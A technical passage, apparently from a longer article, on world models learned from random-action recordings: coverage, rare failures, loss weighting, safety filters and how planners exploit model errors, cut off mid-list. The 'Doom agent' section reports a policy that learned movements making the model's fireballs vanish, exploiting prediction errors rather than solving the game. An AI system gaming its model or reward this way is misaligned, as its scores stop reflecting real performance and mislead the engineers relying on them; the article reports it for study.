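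The second world tests transfer to new mazes. A ball with momentum rolls through a maze on a four-by-four grid. Each dataset has 1 million steps of random pushes, collected in 5, 10, 20 or 40 different layouts. On a single fixed maze, all six methods reached at least 97 percent success. On mazes outside the training data, only PLDM succeeded reliably, even with data from just five layouts. The other methods did worse as the new mazes became less similar to the training mazes.

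This fits the idea of local rules, because a ball bounces off a wall the same way in every maze. PLDM's design may also help. Its predictor applies the same small filters across the whole map, so what it learns about a wall in one corner carries over to the others. The data was also favourable, since every episode began at a random position with a random speed. Random pushes alone would have produced far fewer fast-moving balls.

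Sobal and colleagues point out that all their experiments use simple navigation worlds, so it's unclear whether the findings apply to physical robots.

### From mazes to contact

DINO-WM (Zhou et al., 2024) covers a wider range of tasks. It uses an existing image encoder, DINOv2, and trains only the predictor on recordings from each task. Not all of these recordings come from random actions.

| Task | Training data | Result with replanning |
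|---|---|---|
| Roll a ball through a maze | 2,000 random trajectories | 98% success |
| Go through a door in a wall | 1,920 random trajectories | 96% success |
| Move a two-jointed arm into a pose | 3,000 trajectories | 92% success |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 18,500 expert trajectories, replayed with noise | 90% success |
| Arrange a rope | 1,000 random trajectories | Chamfer distance 0.41 |
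| Gather about a hundred particles | 1,000 random trajectories | Chamfer distance 0.26 |

The last two results are Chamfer distances, not success rates. Chamfer distance measures how far apart two sets of points are, based on the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour in the other set, so lower is better. The best of the other world models in the comparison scored 1.11 on the rope and 0.37 on the particles. DINO-WM clearly learned something useful from random handling of soft objects, but these scores don't show how often the result would have been good enough for a practical task.

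Random data worked very well for the maze and the wall, where the agent only moves itself. For the block, the team started from expert trajectories. A pusher that moves at random probably spends much of its time away from the block and rarely pushes it long enough to produce a useful turn. Even with expert data, the model needed many examples. Its success rate was 8 percent with 200 trajectories, 48 percent with 1,000, and 72 percent with 5,000.

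In the one block-pushing test with random data, Zhou and colleagues trained on 20,000 randomly sampled trajectories with four block shapes and tested on two new shapes. The success rate was 34 percent. They attribute the difficulty to the new shapes, whose physical properties are hard to infer. The test changed both the shapes and the type of data, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the random data.

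In another version of the wall task, the model trained on 10,240 random trajectories with walls and doors in varying positions, and it succeeded in 82 percent of cases with positions it hadn't seen. PLDM succeeded in 34 percent of cases when the door stayed in one place but no training trajectory passed through it. The models and tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but training on doorways in other positions seems to help more than training on plenty of data from both sides of a doorway that no trajectory crosses.

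A model can fail even when its training data has good coverage. Trained on the same random recordings of the fixed wall, DreamerV3 reached 100 percent success, IRIS reached 4 percent and TD-MPC2 never succeeded. TD-MPC2 normally learns from rewards, which this data lacked. Replacing DINO-WM's image encoder with an older one, ResNet, reduced its success from 96 to 12 percent. So when a model trained on random data fails, the data may not be the problem.

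### A puzzle that random play rarely solves

In the game IceSlider, the agent stands on ice among rocks. Each move sends it sliding until it hits a rock or the edge, and it must stop exactly on the goal. Some moves are irreversible and make the level unsolvable. Very few action sequences lead to the goal, as with the combination lock.

*Planning from Pixels in Environments with Combinatorially Hard Search Spaces* (Bagatella, Rolínek and colleagues, 2021) trained a world model for this game on random moves alone. The training data consists of 20 episodes of 20 steps in each of 1,000 levels, or 400,000 steps in total. The planner tries every action from the current state, then every action from each resulting state, and so on, skipping any state it has already reached by another route. It plans again if the real game departs from the prediction.

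This system solved 97 percent of new levels. PPO, a standard algorithm that learns a policy by trial and error, solved 56 percent after training on the same number of levels, although it learned from 50 million steps of its own play.

Random data works here because almost every random move shows how the agent slides and what stops it. Once the model has learned this, the search can use it to find a solution, so the training data doesn't need to include a solved level. Each slide also takes the agent a long way, which probably helps random play visit much of a small board. A combination lock is different because its code is arbitrary, so the right action at step three gives no information about the right action at step four.

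The amount and variety of data still mattered. The system solved 22 percent of new levels when trained on recordings from one level, and 55 percent when trained on recordings from 100. Bagatella and colleagues also found that the planner's first plan worked without correction 83 percent of the time with 400,000 random steps, but only 4 percent of the time with 100,000. Training longer on the smaller set didn't help. Random data can therefore look useless when there is simply too little of it.

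The team also tested an ordinary maze game, in which the agent moves one cell at a time. They had to start each episode at a random position because random actions from the normal start didn't cover enough of the maze. They warn that, in general, uniformly random actions don't give enough coverage.

### The effective horizon

Those results are for individual tasks. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) looks for a general measure of when random exploration is enough. It studies a related problem, in which an agent learns to collect reward by trial and error without a world model. Its 155 test environments come from Atari games, other video games and small grid puzzles, and in all of them an action always has the same result in the same state.

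An action can be scored by the average total reward from taking it once and then acting at random until the episode ends. In about two-thirds of the environments, always choosing the action with the highest score is the best possible policy. PPO solved 80 of the 104 environments with this property, but only 15 of the 51 without it.

This suggests a simple algorithm:

1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions.
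2. Try each sequence r times, acting at random afterwards until the episode ends.
3. Average the total rewards for each sequence, and fix the first action of the best one.
4. Move on to the next step and repeat.

With N possible actions and episodes of T steps, the algorithm takes T²Nᵏr steps in total. Laidlaw and colleagues write this as T²Nᴴ, where H = k + log_N(r). They call H the effective horizon and calculate it using the k and r that need the fewest total steps to find the best policy at least half the time. H is roughly the number of steps the agent has to plan exhaustively before it can rely on random actions.

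For the lock with ten steps and four actions, suppose that only the complete code earns a reward of 1. After the right first action, a random attempt succeeds once in 4⁹ (262,144) tries. The algorithm needs on the order of that many tries to tell the right action from the wrong ones, so H is about 10, the length of the lock. Now suppose that every right action earns 1 until the first mistake, after which nothing earns a reward. The right first action then always leads to a total of at least 1 and a wrong one to 0, so a single try of each is enough. The same is true at every later step, so k and r are both 1, and H is 1. H is still 1 if the agent receives the whole reward only at the end of the episode, because the random attempts run to the end anyway.

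Real games can be much closer to the easy case. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. A 50-step game with three actions could take about 10²⁵ steps to learn in the worst case, but PPO and another standard algorithm, DQN, each learned this part of Freeway in fewer than 1.5 million.

Among the environments that PPO solved, the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.81 with PPO's actual learning time, compared with 0.35 for Liu and Brunskill's covering length. Covering length is the number of episodes that random actions need for an even chance of visiting every state-action pair, so the result supports the idea that an agent can learn to act well without visiting every pair. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) later extended the analysis to environments with chance outcomes, using an algorithm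 that alternates between purely random exploration and training on the results.

One batch of random recordings may not be enough to train a world model, even when the effective horizon is short. The algorithm fixes its first actions before it explores later ones, so its random attempts start further and further along a good path, but in offline training all the recordings start where the data collector put them. Laidlaw and colleagues also note that their measure leaves out generalisation, which matters a lot in the mazes and in IceSlider.

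It also only concerns finding the best actions. The easy version of the lock can have about a million end states, and the algorithm can find the best path after visiting a tiny fraction of them. But a planner that has to avoid accidents may need correct predictions for some of the states the algorithm skipped.

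## What can the model say about failures it has rarely or never seen?

What the model can predict about a failure depends on whether the recordings contain it. With the ledge at cell 20, 10,000 random episodes include about 92 falls, so a model can learn what a fall looks like, although ordinary training does little to encourage this. If the ledge is at cell 40, the recordings almost certainly contain no falls, so anything the model predicts about the drop has to come from a source other than the recordings.

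### Rare failures and the average loss

World models that output probabilities usually train on log loss. At each step the penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Suppose a certain arm movement tips the mug once in 10,000 tries, so the true risk p is 0.0001, and the model puts the risk at one in a million. Compared with a model that has the right probability, its average extra loss per step is

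p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≈ 0.00046 − 0.00010 = 0.00036

where q now stands for the predicted risk of a spill. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. A model that predicts 51.3 percent for an event that happens half the time loses about the same amount. So a network gains as much from polishing a common prediction by 1.3 percentage points as from correcting a hundredfold error about a spill.

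The two errors have very different practical consequences. A robot that makes the movement 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of at least one spill, but the chance calculated from the model's figure is 1 percent.

The recordings contain overwhelming statistical evidence against the model. A million such steps include about 100 spills, and the extra loss over all million steps adds up to about 360 nats. But in training with batches of 256 steps, only about one batch in 40 contains a spill, and the rest push the predicted risk down a little. An engineer who stops training when the average loss levels off may stop long before the model predicts the spill risk correctly.

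Weather forecasting shows on a large scale how an average can hide this. A learned weather model is a world model without actions, because it predicts the next state of the atmosphere and uses that prediction as its next input. *NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) notes that the global models all train on a loss that emphasises the state of the whole atmosphere over local extremes.

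In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three learned models with HRES, the European weather centre's physics-based model. They collected every reading from 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for its place and calendar month. The 2020 readings included 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Across all 2020 weather, the learned models were more accurate than HRES on wind, and two of the three were more accurate on temperature at most forecast ranges. On the records alone, HRES was more accurate for heat, cold and wind at almost every range. The learned models forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, and these errors grew almost in proportion to how far the reading was beyond the old record.

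Part of that failure comes from extrapolation, since a record lies outside the range of the models' training data for that place. Still, someone choosing a model for heatwave warnings by overall score alone would have picked the wrong one.

### Averaging over outcomes

Squared error causes a different problem. Suppose the arm bumps the mug, which stays upright nine times out of ten and otherwise ends up on its side, at 90 degrees. The model can't see what decides the outcome, perhaps the amount of water or a damp patch on the table. If it has to give a single angle x, its average penalty is

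0.9x² + 0.1(90 − x)²

which is smallest at x = 9. The best prediction under squared error is therefore a mug that leans at nine degrees, and no mug ever comes to rest like that. If the mug falls only once in 10,000 bumps, the predicted lean is 0.009 degrees, and a planner can't distinguish it from an upright mug.

This affects safety because water spills only when the mug tilts past a certain angle, say 45 degrees. The predicted angle of nine degrees is well below that, so a planner that checks the prediction finds no spill, even though the true chance of one is 10 percent. In a longer rollout, the next prediction also starts from a mug leaning at nine degrees, and the model has never seen a mug at rest at that angle. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues describe the same effect in weather models trained on squared error, which tend to smooth out sharp wind peaks.

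A model that outputs a distribution over next states can represent "stays up" and "falls" as separate outcomes. Such models have recently done fairly well on tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 cyclones. The two in operational use improved on the physics-based ensemble by a larger relative margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. Learned models are therefore not necessarily weak on rare events. These models had many past cyclones to learn from, though, and *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that also trained on a worldwide database of historical storms. On the cyclones of 2023 to 2025, that model gained an average of a day or more of lead time over leading operational models.

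That model can also generate up to 1,000 possible futures for one forecast instead of the usual 50, and the larger sets capture rare events better. For example, if a world model correctly gives an accident a one in 200 chance, a planner will miss the accident 78 percent of the time if it samples 50 rollouts, but less than 1 percent of the time if it samples 1,000.

### Failure classifiers and loss weights

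Many planners rely on a separate classifier that predicts whether a state is a failure. If 100 of a million steps are failures, a classifier that never predicts failure is 99.99 percent accurate. A much more useful classifier might catch 99 of the 100 failures and raise a false alarm on 1 percent of the safe steps. It would still raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

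The usual remedy is to multiply the loss on every failure by a weight w. This makes the network work harder on failures, but it also changes what the output means. The best prediction q under the weighted loss satisfies

q/(1 − q) = w × p/(1 − p)

If w is 9,999, failures and safe steps have equal total weight, and the network predicts 0.5 for a true risk of one in 10,000. A planner that uses this number uncorrected will treat a very safe movement as if it had a 50% chance of failing. An engineer can recover the true risk by dividing the predicted odds by w and converting the result back to a probability. The weight doesn't add any information, however, because the network still has only 100 failures to learn from, and most of them may be the same kind of fall.

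A world model can seem better at recognizing failures when it has only become more likely to predict failure in general. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested robot world models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. On one group of tasks, a model rated only 2.5 percent of failing action sequences as successes, but it also rated 99.4 percent of successful ones as failures. It scored successes higher than failures about half the time, which is no better than chance.

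Another option is to use the maximum prediction error instead of the average. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) bounds how much reward a robot loses, across a family of environments, by following the model's best policy instead of the truly best one. Under some assumptions, the loss in the worst environment is at most 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest expected prediction error in any environment, where γ is the discount on later rewards. For γ = 0.99, the factor is 39,600, so the bound is useful only when errors are very small. Calculating it also requires the error under a policy that seeks out the model's worst predictions, and a fixed set of random recordings doesn't contain the data to measure that error in places the robot never went.

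### Two worlds with the same recordings

Suppose two corridors are identical except that one has a ledge at cell 40 and the other has continuous floor. The random robot behaves the same way in both until it reaches cell 40, so any recording that ends before that cell is equally probable in both. Given such a recording, a learning algorithm will produce the same model for either corridor, and that model will be wrong about cell 40 in at least one of them.

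The chance that 10,000 random episodes include any visit to cell 40 is about one in 21,000. So with probability 99.995 percent, the two corridors are indistinguishable in the recordings. This probability depends only on the data, so a larger network or a better training method doesn't change it.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds of a ledge after seeing the data equal the odds beforehand times the ratio of the data's probabilities in the two corridors. That ratio is exactly 1, so someone who thought there was a 20 percent chance of a ledge before seeing the recordings should still think so afterwards.

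Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, for systems without actions that can settle into more than one long-term behaviour, as a mug can rest upright or on its side. They show that if the recordings cover only starting points that lead to one of these behaviours, and the model can represent any smooth rule, infinitely many models fit the recorded region perfectly and are badly wrong about the rest.

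They also experimented with the Duffing system, a damped oscillator with two resting positions. They trained three common types of model on four trajectories that all ended at the same resting position, and repeated the training 50 times for each type. The models reproduced the familiar side well but generally failed to reproduce the other resting position. Adding more trajectories from the familiar side didn't help.

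### What a clean record can prove

An engineer with 10,000 episodes and no falls can still make a statistical claim. If each episode has the same chance p of a fall, and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible at the 95 percent level:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n episodes contain no falls, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a fall per episode is about 3/n. For 10,000 episodes without a fall, the bound is 0.0003, or three falls per 10,000 episodes. This bound is correct for the corridor but very cautious, because the true figure is about five in a billion.

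But p is the chance of a fall in an episode of random actions. A plan to walk 40 cells to the right ends in a fall every time, which is consistent with the bound of 0.0003 on p.

The bound of 0.0003 on the failure rate of random episodes gives no useful bound for the plan. A random episode begins with 40 steps to the right with probability 1/2³⁹, since the first step away from the wall is forced. If the plan fails with probability f, random episodes must fail at a rate of at least f/2³⁹. So f is at most 0.0003 × 2³⁹, or about 165 million, which does not constrain a probability. For a walk of five steps, the same calculation gives a useful bound of 0.0048, because the random robot has tried that walk hundreds of times. The bound exceeds 1 for walks of 13 steps or more.

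The rule of three applies to a failure somebody has thought of and can count. For surprises of any kind, there is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Sort the n episodes into kinds, and let N₁ be the number of kinds that occurred exactly once. The chance that the next episode is of a kind not seen before is then roughly

N₁/n

This is because any episode in the collection can stand in for the next one. If we remove one at random, the probability that the rest contain no other of its kind is N₁/n, the share of episodes that are the only one of their kind.

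One could sort the corridor episodes by the farthest cell the robot reached. In a typical set of 10,000 episodes, the overall farthest is around cell 28, and one or two cells are the farthest point of exactly one episode each. If there are two such cells, the estimated chance that the next episode will have a new farthest cell is 2/10,000, or 0.02 percent. An engineer could sort kitchen accidents by type in the same way and roughly estimate how often random movement will produce a new type.

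This estimate also assumes that the next episode comes from the same randomly acting robot. A planner heading for cell 40 is certain to enter new cells after about cell 28. The estimate treats all surprises alike, so another metre of floor counts the same as a drop.

### Help from known physics

The indistinguishability argument assumes that both corridors are possible. Any knowledge that rules one out removes the problem, so a model with the right built-in assumptions can predict a failure that is absent from its training data. Göring and colleagues also prove this for methods that build the rule of motion from a fixed list of mathematical terms. Except in special cases, one trajectory is enough to determine the behaviour everywhere if the list contains the right terms. When the list lacked the cubic term that the Duffing system needs, the same method found a rule that was, at best, right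 only near the data.

HRES probably does better than the learned models on record-breaking weather for the same reason. It solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere, which don't change when a temperature passes its old record. The learned models had no such equations, and their forecasts behaved as if they had a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data.

A model without explicit physics can also sometimes predict unseen behaviour correctly. *Learning Beyond Experience* (Norton, Zhang and Girvan, 2025) used a reservoir computer, a fixed random network in which training adjusts only the output weights. It was trained on ten Duffing trajectories that all settled at one resting position. Given the first ten observations of a new trajectory, the model could predict motion towards the other resting position, which was absent from the training data, and locate that position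 correctly.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which proves only that some wrong models fit the data, not that every method will choose one. The Duffing system also suits the task because one smooth formula governs its whole range of motion. A ledge is more like the spring bumper on the cart's track, which has no effect on recordings in which the cart never reaches it.

### Similar failures elsewhere

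A failure that is missing from the training data for one place may appear in the data for another. In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square of 100 by 100 kilometres. Three learned weather models had been trained on data with no value above 33 millimetres for that area. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that two of them, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted a peak of more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 millimetres.

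The training data contained storms of the same type as the Dubai storm, with as much rain or more, elsewhere in the northern hemisphere. Sun and colleagues think the models transferred what they had learned from these storms, and found no evidence that the models extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. Their evidence is indirect because they did not retrain GraphCast from scratch without the other storms, which would have been too expensive.

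In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers did retrain a model, FourCastNet, after removing all category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from its training data. The retrained model couldn't forecast category 5 cyclones. When they removed those storms from only one ocean basin, it could still forecast category 5 cyclones in that basin. Similarly, in the DINO-WM experiments, training on doors in many positions helped the model handle doors in new positions.

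For a robot that learned from random actions, this suggests checking whether the recordings contain any failure of the same kind. If the arm has knocked a spoon off the table, the model may be able to predict that a mug will fall when pushed over the edge. The model has no such example to generalize from if the arm has never dropped anything from a height.

### Pretrained features

Many robot world models now start from a network already trained on large amounts of video, which presumably includes many falls and spills. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports that such a model, fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations, still generated realistic failures. Small changes to the actions led to missed grasps, and in some rollouts the arm stopped short of the target or drifted away after contact.

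A model that can depict a failure may still not predict one when given the actions that cause it. Xu and colleagues tested this by taking successful demonstrations, altering the actions from some point onwards, for example by loosening the grip or letting go too early, and carrying out the altered actions to see which failed. On one group of LIBERO tasks, this produced 484 failures and 1,196 successes. The released model rated 79 percent of the failures as successes. On a physical arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down, a model adapted only on successful demonstrations gave success-like predictions for 65 of 71 failures.

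The measure used on the physical arm, a distance between image codes, seems to exaggerate how often the model wrongly predicts success. In one set of 15 failing sequences, it classed 13 of the adapted model's predictions as successes, while most human raters saw success in only eight. Eight wrong predictions out of 15 is still a poor result for a model that someone might use to check a plan.

Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on altered sequences, both failed and successful. The table shows how often the LIBERO model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure; guessing would give 50 percent. The altered sequences used in training came only from the Goal tasks.

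| LIBERO tasks | Fine-tuned on the official data only | With altered sequences added |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 49.5% | 74.3% |
| Spatial | 52.2% | 62.9% |
| Object | 46.6% | 58.7% |
| LIBERO-10 | 48.3% | 49.3% |

Some of what the model learned about failure carried over to new tasks, but almost none did on LIBERO-10. Transfer was also uneven when training left out one type of alteration. On the Goal tasks, the model wrongly rated 38 percent of successes as failures, up from 31 percent.

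These models learned mainly from demonstrations, which show only one action in each situation. Xu and colleagues prove that a predictor that ignores the action can fit such data as well as one that uses it. Random recordings avoid this problem because the robot tries many actions in similar situations. A model trained on them should therefore predict better near the starting state, but this doesn't help it predict what happens at a ledge the robot never reached.

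Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested whether world models can predict when a small change in a scene turns success into failure. They searched a simulator of two-armed robots for pairs of nearly identical scenes in which the same policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured the rates again with fresh random seeds so that lucky runs wouldn't distort the comparison. They tested seven world models on 60 pairs, and the models understated the change in 400 of the 420 comparisons. In one pair, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut the policy's success rate in the simulator from 100 percent to zero. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 points.

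### Why the recordings can't confirm the prediction

Suppose a model with pretrained features predicts a drop at cell 40. Engineers normally check a model on recordings held out of training, but those come from the same random robot and also stop short of cell 40, so a model that predicts a drop there and one that predicts open floor will get the same score. Choosing between them requires evidence from outside the recordings, such as a measurement of the corridor or a trusted physical law.

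A prediction can look plausible and still be wrong when the training data doesn't include the failure. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two areas, but the recordings never showed the car entering one of them. When they gave the model actions that would take the car into that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. Each predicted image could look normal, so a check for strange-looking states might have missed the error. A safety filter that relied on the model could then have let the car enter the area.

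Xu et al. and WorldFailBench could count wrong predictions only because they carried out the actions and observed what happened. In the corridor, one deliberate walk of 40 steps would show whether there is a ledge, but it would cause a fall if there is one. With random actions, it would take about 150 million episodes to have an even chance of a single fall.

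## Why do planned actions leave the training data?

A planner leaves the training data because it searches for action sequences with good predicted outcomes, whether or not they resemble the recorded ones. Part of this is intended, because useful tasks often require states that random movements rarely reach. But model errors also steer the search, because a bad plan can score well if it leads to states where the model's predictions are too optimistic. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that a planner that only minimises the distance between the last predicted code and the goal can choose actions, and pass through predicted codes, unlike any in the data.

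### How small errors add up

Suppose the kitchen robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it holds a full mug upright, and nothing after a spill. Later rewards count slightly less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount γ of 0.99. A plan's value is its expected total discounted reward. If the mug never tips, the value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, which is the highest value any plan can have.

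Now suppose the model predicts that the mug never tips, but it actually tips with probability 0.001 at each step. Each prediction misplaces only a thousandth of the probability. The true value of the plan is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 91, so the model overstates it by about 9. The error grows this much because a spill at any step also wipes out all later rewards.

The general result is the simulation lemma. Let e be the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, which is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. Average e over the steps that the plan takes, with the same discount on later steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them correctly, then

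|predicted value − true value| ≤ γe/(1 − γ)²

The factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, appears in the bound once for the number of steps on which an error can happen and again for the largest loss a single error can cause. With e = 0.001, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001/0.0001 = 9.9 out of a possible 100. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that errors in the predicted rewards matter much less because they don't affect later states. An error of 0.001 in every reward adds at most 0.1.

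But e is the average error over the plan, and an engineer can only measure the average over the recordings. The error along the plan can be as large as the measured error multiplied by the coverage coefficient. With a coefficient of 10, an error of 0.001 in the recordings allows an error of 0.01 along the plan, and the bound rises to 99. All values lie between 0 and 100, so this bound rules out almost nothing. The coefficient can also be much larger than 10. It was about 270 for the plan that drives off the ledge at cell 20.

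A single bad prediction can reach the bound of 99. The first step of a plan has 1 percent of the total weight, so an average error of 0.01 could mean that the model is completely wrong about the first step and right about everything else. If the arm knocks the mug over at once and the model predicts that the mug will stay upright, the robot earns 1 instead of 100.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a better bound for models whose error is at most e in every state. The usual lemma overcounts, because it lets the model misplace the same probability again and again, although a mug that has already spilled can't spill a second time. With correct rewards, their bound is

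1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))

For e = 0.01 this gives about 50 instead of 99. The bound can't be improved further, because the mug that tips once in a thousand steps reaches it exactly. Random recordings that stop short of cell 40 don't meet the bound's condition, since they give no limit on the model's error there, so an engineer who has only those recordings can't claim the better bound for a plan that goes to the ledge. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that improvements have to come from how the model is trained, since there is little left to gain from tighter analysis.

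Shorter rollouts also help. With an error of 0.001 per step and no discount, the predicted total over ten steps can be wrong by at most 0.045 out of 10, or less than half a percent. Over 100 steps, it can be wrong by 4.95 out of 100, or about 5 percent. The 2022 survey gives this as the reason some methods keep their rollouts below about ten steps. But a rollout can also be too short for planning. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that planning fails when the target lies beyond the end of the rollout, even if the predictor is perfect.

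### The best-looking plan is usually overrated

The simulation lemma assumes a fixed plan. But a planner compares thousands of plans and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome, which tends to favor plans whose outcomes the model overestimates, even if the model has no overall bias.

Suppose 1,000 plans have the same true value, and the model's prediction for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, which on average is 3.2σ above the true value. With 10 plans the average overestimate would be 1.5σ, and with 10,000 it would be 3.9σ. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it occurs even though the average error over all the plans is zero.

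Selection also explains why planners tend to choose unfamiliar actions. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 plans resemble the recordings and the other 990 do not. Each familiar plan has a true value of 10 points, and the model's errors on these plans have a standard deviation of 1. Each unfamiliar plan is worth nothing, and the errors have a standard deviation of 5. The best familiar plan will have a predicted value of about 11.5 and the best unfamiliar one about 16, so the planner will almost always pick an unfamiliar plan, even though it is worth nothing.

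If the planner had compared only 10 plans of each kind, the best unfamiliar plan would have scored about 8, and the planner would usually have chosen correctly. A longer search can therefore lead to a worse plan. CEM may strengthen the effect, because each round samples near the plans that scored best in the previous round, including any that scored well because of model error.

These figures are only a guide, because real errors aren't independent. Two nearly identical plans have nearly the same error, so 9,000 similar candidates count as far fewer independent ones. An error that all the plans share doesn't affect the choice. But errors caused by missing failures in the data don't average out to zero, because a model trained without any falls can only underestimate the risk of falling at the ledge.

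In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by carrying out plans chosen by a planner. They used 112 short tasks from Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door or turning on a tap. CEM used a version of DINO-WM to search for the plan whose predicted final code was closest to the goal. A task counted as a full success if both the object and the hand ended within 5 centimetres of their goals. The plan with the lowest predicted distance failed in 68 of the tasks. In all 68, the real distance was larger than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3. In one case, the predicted image showed an open door, but the real door stayed half open.

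The distance itself separated successes from failures well. When Jia and colleagues applied it to the images that the arm really reached, it ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 94 percent of the time. When they applied it to the model's predictions of the same plans, the figure was 54 percent, which is close to guessing. Making the search four times larger lowered the predicted distance in 108 of the 112 tasks, but full successes fell from 45 to 43. With a second model, JEPA-WM, full successes rose from 27 to 34, a gain that could well be chance.

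Jia and colleagues tested the models on the same kinds of task the models had trained on, so the selection effect doesn't require an unfamiliar environment. In a related test on 168 new task instances, the team gave the model 30 segments of expert demonstrations that started and ended in roughly the right place. Letting the model pick the best segment solved at most 87 tasks, while averaging all 30 without using the model solved 127. The model's poor choices don't fully explain this gap, because the averaged plan also benefited from the known goal position of the hand. However, the averaged plan also moved the object to its goal more often.

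Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, found a similar weakness in a maze where a ball has to reach a goal. They carried out 64 candidate plans from the first and last rounds of a small CEM search and compared the plan the model scored highest with the best one available. On a scale where 0 means always picking the best plan and 1 means picking at random, the model's picks came out at 0.39 in the first round and 0.61 in the last. The model was therefore less useful for ranking the last-round plans, which the search had reached by using the model's own scores.

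Zhang and Li think this is because the last candidates are all alike and so harder to tell apart. Selecting for favourable errors would produce the same pattern, and one of their controls suggests that prediction errors matter a lot in this maze. When they scored the real final images instead of the predicted ones, the figure for the last round dropped from 0.61 to 0.06.

### The Doom agent

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 Doom experiment. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player must move sideways to survive. An episode lasts at most 2,100 time steps, or about a minute, and the level is solved if the player survives for more than 750 steps on average. The world model learned from random play and also predicted whether the player would die. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a small policy, with 1,088 parameters, entirely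 inside the model.

In the first attempts, the policy learned movements that kept the model's monsters from firing a single shot in some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the policy's movements made it vanish. None of this works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually succeed by visiting states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Their policy also received the model's internal memory as an input, which made errors easier to find, much as a player could cheat more easily with access to the game console's memory.

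Their remedy was to make the model more random. A temperature setting controls how widely the computer samples from the model's distribution over next codes. At a low temperature it nearly always takes the most likely one, and raising the temperature makes unlikely ones come up more often. The table shows the average survival time, in steps, of policies trained at different temperatures, with the spread after the ±.

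| Temperature in training | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, 0.1, the policy survived for nearly the whole episode in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the game. That difference is small compared with the spread, so it's safer to say that training taught the policy nothing useful. The cause was also a little different from the vanishing fireballs. At this temperature, the policy could survive in the model without finding a trick, because firing is never the most likely next event and so the monsters never fire, whatever the player does.

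Adding randomness helped a great deal. At a temperature of 1.15, the policy did better in the real game than in the model and easily solved the level. Random data was therefore enough for this task once the policy could no longer rely on the model's errors. But Ha and Schmidhuber had to play the real game to find out which temperature worked. An engineer with only the scores from the model would have chosen 0.10, which did worse in the real game than any other setting in the table.

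### Errors that nobody tests

A robot that keeps learning while it acts has some protection against exploitation. When its model predicts too good an outcome at a place, the robot goes there, records what happens, and trains on the result. In offline training the robot never goes there, so the error remains for as long as the planner or policy uses the model.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, isolated this effect in 31 simulated tasks, which included walking robots, robot arms and simple video games. They used DreamerV3, a system that trains a policy on rollouts in a world model, and compared three kinds of agent:

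- The Active agent collects its own data as it learns, for a million steps.
- The Passive agent trains offline on the Active agent's complete recordings, which are all available to it from the start.
- The Tandem agent trains offline on exactly the same batches as the Active agent, in the same order. Only the random numbers that its networks start from are different.

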